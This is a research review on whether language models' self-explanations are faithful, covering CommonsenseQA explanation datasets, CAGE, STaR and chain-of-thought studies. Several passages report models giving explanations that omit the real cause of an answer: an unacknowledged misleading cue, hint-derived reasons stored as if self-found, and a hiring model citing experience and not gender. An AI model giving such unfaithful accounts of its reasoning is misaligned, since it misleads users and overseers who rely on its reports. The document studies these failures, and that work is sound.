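2. No question-answering model took part. The annotators saw no model's answer, scores or internal computation.
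3. What they wrote therefore depends on the question, the choices, the gold answer and the annotator. It would be the same whatever process a model later used.
4. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process that led a particular model to its answer.

Close agreement with the human reason therefore shows, at most, that a model's self-explanation resembles something a person wrote to support the answer. This is a rough measure of plausibility and can't establish that the explanation is faithful.

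Two models could answer the hamburger question with "have fun" for different reasons, one because it associates friends with enjoyment and the other because it looks for a verb. After fine-tuning on CoS-E, both may write, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Both explanations would match the human reason exactly and so get the same score, but only the first model's could be true. If the second model instead wrote that it had looked for a verb, its explanation would be faithful but its score would fall.

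Wrong answers cause the same problem. If a model chooses "tasty" and gives an accurate explanation, that it associates hamburgers with taste, the explanation will not match the human-written reason, because that reason supports a different answer.

CoS-E workers explained the gold answer to each question, but the task called it the "predicted output" and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" This wording could give the impression that a model had made a prediction and that the second premise is false. Rajani and colleagues also describe explanations as a way to put into words the reasoning that models learn in training, and they propose CoS-E as data for evaluating a model's reasoning capabilities. This is reasonable if the capability is writing a good argument for an answer, but a model can write such an argument without having used it to choose the answer.

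The reasons may not even record how a person answers the question. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators explaining someone else's answer may not agree with it, and that an unsure annotator can offer only a hypothesis or a guess. They recommend that the same person give both the answer and the explanation, or at least confirm that they accept the answer, but CoS-E did neither. Even with this precaution, people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

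A more serious objection to the third premise is that language models learn from human writing, so they may often answer everyday questions for the reasons people would give. A human reason would then be a good guess at the model's reason. This is possible, so the premise holds only for the dataset taken by itself. If separate evidence showed that a particular model uses the same considerations as people, the human reasons could tell us something about that model. But similarity between the model's explanations and the human reasons can't provide this evidence, because fine-tuning on human reasons would produce similar text whether or not the model used those considerations.

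Agreement with the recorded explanation is not a very good measure even of plausibility. Both datasets have one explanation per question, but most answers have several good reasons, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a model may lose credit for a convincing reason that differs from the recorded one. In CoS-E v1.11 the recorded reason may be the sentence about rivers, which no sensible explanation will resemble. Sun and colleagues avoid scores based on shared words because they consider such scores unsuitable for measuring either plausibility or faithfulness. It is better to ask people directly, as *ACORN* (2024) did. It collected human ratings of explanations for CommonsenseQA, including those in CoS-E, which it describes as "notoriously uninformative to humans".

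### What the human reasons are still good for

Even if this argument is right, a model can still learn the form of an explanation from the data. This matters because nobody can test a self-explanation for faithfulness until the model produces one.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the training teaches the model more than the form. In CoS-E and ECQA the task is always to defend the gold answer, so a model trained on them practices defending answers but never reporting that it guessed. Fine-tuning on all of CoS-E v1.11 may also expose the model to the sentence about rivers some 400 times. Developers now have less need for such data because they can prompt a model for an explanation. *ACORN* includes explanations obtained this way from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and considers them high-quality, although some contained irrelevant information.

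Researchers also use these datasets to evaluate explanation methods and metrics. *FaithLM*, which proposes a method for making language models' explanations more faithful, tested it on the first 500 ECQA items. *REV* (2022), which proposes a metric for scoring rationales, used both ECQA and CoS-E v1.11. A test of faithfulness relies mainly on the questions and answer choices, which CommonsenseQA already provides without written reasons. The evidence has to come from what the model does when researchers intervene.

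Researchers can nevertheless use human reasons to choose what to change in a question when testing a model, much as the deletion tests on CoQA used the highlighted spans. One CommonsenseQA question describes people getting ready for a really long hike and asks what one of them put the food in. The choices are "recycling center", "house" and "backpack", and the CoS-E worker wrote, "Backpacks are used on hikes". To test whether a model that answers "backpack" also relies on the hike, a researcher could replace the hike with a drive home from the supermarket. If the model still answers "backpack", it may have been matching food with containers.

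## Models that write their own commonsense reasons

Rajani and colleagues used CoS-E to train a model that writes reasons for new questions. The model is half of a system called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE), in which GPT writes the reason and BERT picks the answer. For the question about packing food for a really long hike, GPT wrote, "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies." This reason is clearer than many of the human ones and supports the answer, but it doesn't mention the hike, so it would fit equally well if the system had ignored the hike.

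### How CAGE works

During fine-tuning, GPT's input for each question is

*C* = "question, choice 1, choice 2, or choice 3? commonsense says"

and it learns to continue this text with the human reason from CoS-E. Write *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for the tokens of that reason, and Θ for GPT's parameters. Training adjusts Θ to maximize

Σᵢ log P(*e*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁, *C*; Θ)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that GPT assigns to the next token of the human-written reason. The number *k* is how many earlier tokens GPT can use, and it is always larger than the length of the reason. The sum rises as the reason becomes more probable, so this is ordinary next-token training on human-written reasons.

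The gold answer does not appear in the formula, but it influences GPT indirectly because the CoS-E workers wrote reasons that support it. To make "Backpacks are used on hikes" a probable continuation, GPT has to give the backpack a higher probability than the house or the recycling center, so its reasons can contain a guess at the answer.

After fine-tuning, GPT generates a reason of at most 20 tokens for every training and development question. BERT then scores each answer choice, using the question, GPT's reason and that choice as input. BERT is trained on the gold answers, but GPT gets no training signal from BERT, so no part of the training rewards GPT for describing what BERT does.

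In the answer-then-explain version, the input ends with an answer and "because" instead of "commonsense says", and the objective is otherwise the same. GPT receives the gold answer in training and a predicted answer afterwards. Including the answer did not always improve the explanation. When the question was what feeling you can get from knitting, and the answer was "relaxation", the explain-then-answer version generated "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", while the answer-then-explain version just repeated the question.

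Rajani and colleagues say the answer-then-explain version beat the best earlier model by 6%, but their accuracy tables do not include that version. They report the same margin for a BERT model that read human reasons only during training. A reason written after an answer cannot improve it, so it is unclear what the 6% refers to.

### Higher accuracy on one version, lower on the next

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. In the middle column, BERT read human reasons during training but no reasons during the test.

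| Test | No reasons | Human reasons in training only | CAGE reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA v1.0, development set | 63.8 | 65.5 | 72.6 |
| CommonsenseQA v1.0, test set | – | 60.2 | 64.7 |
| CommonsenseQA v1.11, test set | 56.7 | 58.2 | 55.7 |
| SWAG | 84.2 | – | 83.6 |
| Story Cloze Test | 89.8 | – | 89.5 |

GPT's reasons raised accuracy on the v1.0 development set by 8.8 points. On the test set, CAGE scored about ten points more than the best earlier model, a version of GPT that reached 54.8%. That gain is the paper's headline result, but it overstates what the reasons contributed, because CAGE also answers with BERT instead of GPT. Rajani and colleagues give no v1.0 test score for BERT without reasons.

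The benefit disappeared on the five-choice questions of v1.11. CAGE scored one point less than BERT alone, although Rajani and colleagues saw no obvious problems in the reasons. One question was where you can store spare linens near your socks. GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place for linens. The gold answer is "dresser drawers", but BERT chose another option, so a user would have seen a reason that supported a different answer from the one given.

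Rajani and colleagues also had GPT write reasons for the Story Cloze Test and for SWAG, a dataset that asks what happens next in a video. They didn't train GPT on either dataset, and accuracy fell slightly on both. GPT wrote "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar" for a story about a man who makes his own pickles.

Sun and colleagues found a much larger loss on the five-choice questions. They trained one T5 model to write reasons and another to answer with those reasons in its input. The second model scored between 44% and 46%, while a T5 model trained and tested without reasons scored 57%. Crowdworkers judged that 38% of the reasons from the model trained on CoS-E and 42% of those from the model trained on ECQA added background knowledge, compared with 46% and 63% of the corresponding human-written reasons.

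Sun and colleagues suspect that the generated reasons contain too much noise to be useful in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answering models had evidently learned to use reasons. The same models scored up to 77% when given human CoS-E reasons at test time, and up to 93% with ECQA explanations. A likely cause is that the model that generated the reasons had been trained on the human reasons for the training questions, so its reasons for those questions were unusually good. The answering model could then have learned to rely on generated reasons, which were much less reliable for new questions.

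### What a gain in accuracy proves

The v1.0 result shows that GPT's text was useful input for BERT. BERT made some use of reasons, since its accuracy fell when Rajani and colleagues gave it misleading ones. But text can be useful to BERT without explaining how BERT works. GPT generated its reason before BERT chose an answer, and it would have generated the same text for any other classifier. The gain could have been just as large if BERT had responded only to the word "food".

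The gain doesn't show how GPT reasons either. GPT and BERT learned from different text, so GPT may have learned facts about backpacks that BERT did not, and its reason may indicate which answer GPT would choose. Researchers could test whether a bare hint would have worked as well by giving BERT only the name of the choice that GPT rates most likely.

Rajani and colleagues offer some evidence against such a simple account. GPT's reasons name at least one of the answer choices 43% of the time, and only 21% of those reasons name the choice that BERT then picks. So the reason names BERT's answer in about 9% of all cases, too few for copying to be the main source of the benefit. A reason can still point to an answer without naming it, as "a good time" does for "have fun". The figures also imply that about a third of the reasons name one or more choices but not the one BERT picks, so it is odd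 to treat them as explanations of its choice.

GPT learned to write what CoS-E workers had written. Nothing in its training justifies the description in *Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning in Neural Networks*, Salesforce AI Research's blog post on the project, which says GPT learned to look at a question and "write down what it is thinking". Salesforce AI Research is more careful about the smaller gain from showing BERT human reasons only during training. It admits it doesn't fully understand why this helps, and speculates that the reasons contain information about how the world works.

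### One model for the answer and the reason

Because CAGE uses one network to write the reason and another to choose the answer, it is easy to see that the reason doesn't describe the classifier. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used one model for both. They fine-tuned T5 to write an answer and then a reason for it whenever the input began with "explain". When asked what you can use to store a book while traveling, the model wrote "backpack", followed by "books are often found in backpacks".

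The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, answered 82.7% of the CoS-E development questions correctly. The best earlier result was 83.7%, and the researchers scored 80.4% on a sample they answered by hand. A version with 220 million parameters scored only 59.4%, so size made a large difference.

Narang and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 questions with the model's answer and reason, and asked whether the reason supported the answer. A majority of the five raters accepted the model's reason in 30% of cases. Under the same procedure, raters accepted only 16% of the human reasons in CoS-E. The model's higher score is more a further sign of the dataset's poor quality than of the model's ability.

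Narang and colleagues also measured how closely reasons matched those in CoS-E, using BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases. The model scored 5.17, while reasons the researchers had carefully written themselves scored 0.51. They think the model had picked up quirks of the dataset. A higher score therefore meant closer imitation of CoS-E and had little to do with how good the reason was.

The model needed surprisingly few human reasons to learn from. When Narang and colleagues kept all the gold answers but only 100 of the human reasons, accuracy and BLEU stayed about the same, and the model's reasons looked as good to the researchers as before. A hundred sentences can't contain the knowledge needed to explain over a thousand new questions, so that knowledge must have come mostly from earlier training, while the examples taught the model what form a reason should take. The model could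 even write reasons for CommonsenseQA after seeing only e-SNLI explanations, though less reliably. Asked where to obtain a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and explained that "A bass fiddle is an instrument."

When one model produces both the answer and the reason, the reason could describe how the model reached its answer, because the same parameters produce both, but this isn't necessarily likely. Training rewards reasons that resemble human ones, and the model could write "books are often found in backpacks" simply because the word "backpack" is already there. Narang and colleagues accept this, calling their method a surface-level improvement and warning that the model might just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

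### Reasons from a few examples

If a hundred examples are enough to teach a model the form, the few that fit into a prompt might be enough too. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tried this method, called few-shot prompting, with GPT-3. It requires no further training. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 questions, each with its gold answer and a reason, followed by a new question and its gold answer. GPT-3 then wrote the missing reason. The researchers included the gold answer because they had found it hard to judge a reason fairly when they disagreed with the answer it defended.

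Three crowdworkers then compared GPT-3's reason with the human one for each of 250 questions. The table gives their preferences in percent.

| Human reasons from | Examples in the prompt | Human reason preferred | Tie | GPT-3's reason preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | From CoS-E | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | Written by the researchers | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| CoS-E | Written by the researchers, with filter | 2.9 | 3.6 | 93.5 |
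| ECQA | From ECQA | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| ECQA | Written by the researchers | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| ECQA | Written by the researchers, with filter | 19.9 | 10.0 | 70.1 |

The quality of GPT-3's explanations depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. When those came from CoS-E, GPT-3 sometimes copied the sentence about rivers and valleys, including the misspelling. Its explanations were clearly better than CoS-E's and about as good as ECQA's when the researchers wrote the examples themselves. For the filtered results, GPT-3 wrote five reasons per question, and a second model, trained on crowdworkers' judgments, selected the one people were most likely to accept.

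The results against ECQA need some caution. Raters saw only the gold answer, not the other choices, so ECQA's arguments against those choices may have seemed unnecessary. In a separate study, raters found that GPT-3's unfiltered reasons added less new information than ECQA's. In the filtered comparison with ECQA, agreement between raters was only 0.05, barely above chance, so the 70.1% figure is weak evidence about any individual reason.

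A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to whether the reasons are true. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked GPT-3 to answer the same questions, and it got 50.8% of them right. They then compared the reasons it had written for the correct answers to the questions it got right with those for the questions it got wrong. Raters gave both groups an average of 0.5 for acceptability, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when asked whether new information in the reason supported the answer, they gave an average of 0.7 for the questions GPT-3 got right and 0.3 for those it got wrong.

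So people found GPT-3's reasons equally acceptable whether or not it would have given the answer itself. When its own answer was different, the reason can't have been a true account of how it chose, because the reason supported another answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that ratings of acceptability don't show whether a reason is faithful. The prompt required GPT-3 to justify the answer supplied, and a reason it gave for its own answer might still be faithful.

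### Training on reasons that led to the right answer

CAGE, WT5 and the GPT-3 study all used written reasons as models to imitate. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model generate most of its own training reasons instead. They started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and ten CommonsenseQA questions with worked reasons. The method, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", repeats a loop:

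1. The model reads the ten examples and writes a reason and then an answer for each of the 9,741 training questions.
2. The program keeps the reasons that led to the gold answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the gold answer in the input as a hint, and the model tries again. The program keeps the new reason if it ends in the gold answer, but removes the hint from the stored example.
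4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The loop stops when accuracy no longer improves. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximately maximizes

*J* = Σᵢ E[𝟙(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ)]

where *y*ᵢ is the gold answer to question *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's answer, and 𝟙 is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *J* is therefore the number of correct answers to expect. The model writes a reason on the way to each answer, but the reason earns credit only through the answer that follows it.

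The table gives accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development questions, where random guessing would score about 20%.

| Model | Output | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted | Answer only | 20.9 |
| GPT-J, prompted | Reason, then answer | 36.6 |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), prompted | Reason, then answer | 55.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on gold answers | Answer only | 60.0 |
| GPT-J with STaR, no hints | Reason, then answer | 68.8 |
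| GPT-J with STaR, hints | Reason, then answer | 72.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on gold answers | Answer only | 73.0 |

With hints, GPT-J almost matched a model about 30 times its size and beat its own directly fine-tuned version by 12.5 points. This is better evidence than CAGE's that written reasons can help a model answer, because the same network writes the reason and then the answer. But the training differed in other ways too, including that the researchers put the ten worked examples in the input during fine-tuning. Without those examples, the version with no hints scored 60.9%, hardly more than direct fine-tuning, and the version with hints scored 69.9%.

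Selecting reasons by whether they lead to the correct answer lets some bad reasons through. With five choices, a model that reasons badly will still be right about one time in five by chance, and Zelikman and colleagues describe several failures that ended in the correct answer. In one, the model states that the answer must have a certain property, asserts that one choice has it, and concludes that this choice is correct, without explaining why. When the model generated more varied reasons, it reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on these produced consistently weaker models.

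On questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after the training, crowdworkers were nevertheless 30% more likely to rank the STaR reason above the earlier one, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human reason from CoS-E. Zelikman and colleagues don't take these preferences as a sign of human-level explanations. They attribute them to the difficulty of getting good reasons from crowdworkers.

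The hints make the model's reasons less reliable as explanations of its answers. Suppose the model gets the linens question wrong, then sees "dresser drawers" marked as correct and writes a sensible argument for it. The stored example contains the question, the argument and the answer, but not the hint that probably led the model to that answer. It reads as if the model had found the answer by reasoning. The final training set included reasons of this kind for 8.5% of the original questions. Including them improved accuracy, as intended, but it also meant training the model on explanations that leave out a main influence on the answer.

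### Contradictory reasons

All these models produce one reason at a time, and a single plausible sentence gives a reader little to check. Several reasons from the same model may conflict. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that searches for inputs on which a model contradicts itself. The method found a significant number of contradictions in a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In a typical pair, one reason would be that an image contains a dog and the other that the same image does not.

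At least one statement in such a pair is false about the image, but both may still be accurate accounts of the model's reasoning, as Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), points out. The fault may lie in how the model decides or in how it writes its explanations. Perhaps the wording of one input led the model to treat the image as containing a dog, and the wording of the other led it to treat the image as not containing one. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the contradiction would reflect a real inconsistency in how the model decides.

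Consistency doesn't show that a model's explanations are faithful either. A model that always picks the choice containing a verb could explain its answer to every question about friends by saying that people enjoy company. Its explanations would be consistent, but none would give the real reason for its choice.

Commonsense reasons can be checked the same way. CAGE generated the reason that knitting is the only relaxing thing. If it later generated a reason that recommended a warm bath for relaxation, the two would conflict, which would show that the first did not reflect a stable belief about the world. The conflict would not show whether the association between knitting and relaxation led to the answer, though that association quite possibly did.

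### How current models explain their answers

Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 often write chains of thought much longer than the two or three sentences in STaR. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes extending STaR's loop from the steps of a solution to the strategies for finding one. It stresses that the loop needs questions with known answers but does not need human-written reasons for those answers.

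A user can also ask the model afterwards why it gave an answer. The model then generates a new explanation from the conversation so far. If the original chain of thought is still in the input, the model can summarize it. If the software has removed it, the model has only the question and its own answer, much like GPT in CAGE when it continues the text after the word "because". The two explanations can then differ, and the later one may read better because the model is writing it for a reader.

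CommonsenseQA is no longer very difficult for models. People score about 89% on the five-choice version, and Xu and colleagues claimed human parity in the title of a December 2021 paper. Further gains are hard to interpret because some questions have no clear answer. Zelikman and colleagues mention one in which Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The choices include an airport and a train station, and the gold answer is the train station. Developers now mostly test their newest models on harder questions, so CommonsenseQA scores for those models are less common and less informative.

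Question-answering models can therefore explain their answers in the sense that they produce fluent reasons that people accept, often more readily than reasons written by other people. None of the training methods above rewarded a model for accurately describing how it chose its answer. Neither the fluency of a reason nor the accuracy of the answer can show whether the reason describes how the model made its choice.

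## What it means for an explanation to be true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

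The notation in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) makes the distinction easier to see. A faithfulness score there has the form

F(*x*, *y*, ε, *M*)

where *x* is the input, *y* the answer, ε the explanation and *M* the model. We can check whether ε is factually correct or plausible without *M*, but not whether it is faithful. This is why Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, build separate test data for every model they study.

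*Walk the Talk?* (2025) replaces "reasoning process" with two measurable scores for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect on the model's answer. The second, the explanation-implied effect, depends on how likely the model's explanations are to indicate that the concept affected the answer. Faithfulness on a question is how well the two sets of scores align, and a model's faithfulness on a dataset is the average over its questions. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful by citing a concept that had little effect or by omitting one that had a large effect.

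### Cases that test the definition

A true and sensible reason is unfaithful if it played no part in the answer, like the remark about a good time from a model that only looked for a verb. An explanation can also be faithful but false. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is "bedroom". A model might have wrongly learned that talk radio is on only at night, and chosen "bedroom" for that reason. The explanation "Talk radio is only on at night, when people are in bed" would then be faithful. Few readers would accept it, but it would help a developer more than a sensible remark about privacy because it would show what needs correcting.

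Two systems can also give identical answers for different reasons. One program decides whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, and another divides the number by two and checks for a remainder. They agree on every whole number. "It ends in 4" is a faithful explanation of the first program's answer for 34, but not of the second's, which has no step that looks at the last digit.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a different standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. By this standard the explanation is equally good for both programs, because the last digit predicts both perfectly. Prediction may be all a user needs, but a developer who wants to repair the second program would look for a step that doesn't exist. Two language models might also agree on every question anyone has tried and differ on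 the next one. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it isn't the same as faithfulness.

The hardest case is an explanation that is true of the model but incomplete. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant mainly because of her gender and slightly because of her limited experience, and the explanation mentions only her experience. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) uses the term "decision fidelity" for whether the input and the explanation together are enough to derive the model's decision. This explanation could do well on that measure, since limited experience points toward rejection and the measure doesn't require an explanation to include every relevant factor. The explanation does badly on the comparison in *Walk the Talk?* because it omits the concept with the largest effect. A readable explanation can't list every influence on a large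 network, but it has to include the decisive one to count as faithful.

Helping users make better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers.

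What counts as "the model" also matters. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, a system that builds a network of statements from a language model, uses a logical solver to find a consistent set of them, and answers from that set. The final set is a faithful explanation of the whole system's answer because the system answers from it. The paper makes no claim about how the language model within the system works.

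### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers usually can't directly compare an explanation with a network's reasoning, so they test for something they expect to accompany faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, which they present as the field's working definitions without claiming that they are correct.

The **model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models that always give the same answers must be unfaithful to at least one of them. The assumption also justifies testing whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model, for instance by asking people to work out the model's answer from the input and the explanation. But the assumption is false in general, because the two even-number programs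 give the same answers through different processes, and a method would be correct to explain them differently.

The **prediction assumption** is that a given model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This justifies changing an input slightly and checking that the explanation stays much the same when the answer does. If a model answers "have fun" whether the friends are eating hamburgers or pizza, but gives companionship as the reason in one case and hunger in the other, the test counts against its explanations. However, the two words may have led to different computations that happened to produce the same answer.

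Tests that delete words, such as the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures used on passages, rely on the **linearity assumption**, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This assumption often fails for language. In "not bad", the effect of "not" depends entirely on "bad", so there is no correct way to divide the credit between the two words. Jacovi and Goldberg note that they do not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption.

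All three are more useful for catching unfaithful explanations than for confirming faithful ones, because a single counterexample shows that an explanation is unfaithful, while proving it faithful would require checking a very large number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg add two rules for any such test. It should not ask people to judge the quality of the explanation, because people who don't know how the model works can only judge plausibility. It should also not rely on gold answers, because an explanation should be true of the model whether the answer is right or wrong.

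Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough will find such an input and can declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input, so that researchers can say when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

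### When the model's answers vary

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that none of the three assumptions holds for language models that explain themselves. The model assumption is in doubt because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. The prediction assumption is in doubt because a small change in wording, such as removing a comma, can change the answer, and so can asking for an explanation. The linearity assumption is in doubt because models sometimes still predict a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment, presumably by relying on what they learned in training.

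The first of these problems is partly statistical. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "have fun" in 60% of runs and "tasty" in 40%. Two runs on the same question will disagree 48% of the time. A researcher who ran the model once, removed the friends from the question and ran it again could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the removal. With 100 runs of each version, a fall in "have fun" answers from 60% to 20% would be clear. The explanation then has to account for a change in the probability of an answer, rather than a single switch from one answer to another.

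Another solution is to remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable token, as Cheah and colleagues do. This makes answers easier to compare, but a shift in probability from 51% to 49% can change the answer, while a much larger shift from 95% to 55% may not.

Running an edited question a thousand times measures the edit's effect very precisely, but the model is still sensitive to wording, so the runs don't separate the effect of the missing friends from that of the new sentence structure. To separate them, researchers also need control edits that change the wording but keep the meaning. More samples don't solve the problem of missing words either, because a model may fall back on its training every time the evidence is removed.

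Averages also hide differences between runs. A model might choose "have fun" because of the friends in half its runs and because of the verb in the other half. An explanation that mentions only the friends would then be faithful in some runs and not in others, but the average effect of the friends wouldn't show which. If a model is always influenced by something it never mentions, repeated sampling will show that the omission is consistent but won't correct it.

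Herrewijnen and colleagues call deletion tests unsuitable for language models, but they accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that attributes the answer to the deleted words. These positions are compatible if we treat the result as evidence rather than proof. Their objections are strong against studies that use one run and one wording, but weaker against the idea of faithfulness itself, because a process that involves chance still has causes, which an explanation can describe well or badly.

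### Reporting a cause and being one

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to reflect how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the generated reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes before the answer. Cheah and colleagues use "causal faithfulness" to mean only that the answer depends on the reasoning. Their usage is more convenient here because it separates the question of whether an explanation reports what caused the answer from the question of whether the explanation itself helped cause it.

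An example from Cheah and colleagues shows how an explanation can pass the first test and fail the second. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that he did it to be helpful. The researchers then add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Suppose the model now answers that he wanted to take credit, and explains that secrecy suggests he was hiding something. It has correctly reported what changed its answer, but it wrote the explanation after the answer, so deleting the explanation would not have changed the answer.

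In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) picked an answer option at random and added a misleading cue to the question, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors that option. They selected the cases in which the model switched to that option and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the cue. They also measured the model's probability for its final answer after each reasoning step.

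R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, often didn't acknowledge the cue on CommonsenseQA. When it didn't, its probability for the suggested answer still rose, on average, as the reasoning went on. The text helped lead the model to its answer but left out a decisive reason for it. By contrast, when QwQ-32B acknowledged using the cue on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its probability for the suggested answer was high from the start and barely moved. These are averages, and acknowledging one cue doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought faithful, but they show that influencing the answer and acknowledging the cue don't guarantee each other.

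It isn't always desirable for a model's answer to depend on its written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model that already has the right answer but has a chain of thought with a mistake in it. If the model answers correctly despite the mistake, most users will be glad, but the written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

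In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of their own behavior. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

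Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead infer them from common ideas about why people do things. Shoppers know that quality is a good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, so they cite quality. A language model trained on human writing could produce plausible reasons in a similar way. But a shopper may really have felt that the last pair was the softest and chosen it for that reason. "It was the softest" would then accurately describe part of the process but leave out the effect of the pair's position on how soft it felt.

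The shoppers weren't lying when they failed to name a cause, so a model's failure to name one doesn't show that it is deceiving anyone. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people can report causes accurately without access to their own mental processes, when the real cause is obvious and is the kind people expect. A model's explanation might be right for the same reason. This weakens one argument from Herrewijnen and colleagues, who doubt that self-explanations are faithful because a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs.

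A model's explanation still needs testing, even though people also misstate their reasons. The stockings study revealed this error in people because the researchers knew that the pairs were identical and compared many people's choices with their stated reasons. Researchers can do similar checks much more easily with a language model, because they can run it thousands of times on edited questions without it remembering the previous attempt.

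### Explanations and reliance on wrong answers

Plausible explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, even to people who know the subject well. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQA, a dataset about social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both the answer labelled correct and one wrong answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings in all.

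An argument in favor raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.45 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.47 on Social IQA, but it lowered the rating of gold answers by 0.44 and 0.26 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt it. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between gold and wrong answers shrank from about 1.9 points to about 1. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed to these changes. But within the new study, wrong CommonsenseQA answers scored 2.86 with an argument in favor and 1.96 with one against, and that difference is harder to attribute to the raters.

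This experiment measures persuasion rather than reliance. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that people don't need a computer's help with questions like those in CommonsenseQA. Of the 53 explanation datasets they reviewed, they consider 17 suitable for studying reliance and recommend only four, which also involve higher risks.

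Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used questions that people couldn't easily answer themselves, based on surprising facts from children's books. Each of 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions with the help of an imaginary AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well the response justified its answer.

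| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Justification rating, right | Justification rating, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones (second row), which is more worrying. The researchers produced these explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, so the explanations could not describe how anyone had arrived at that answer.

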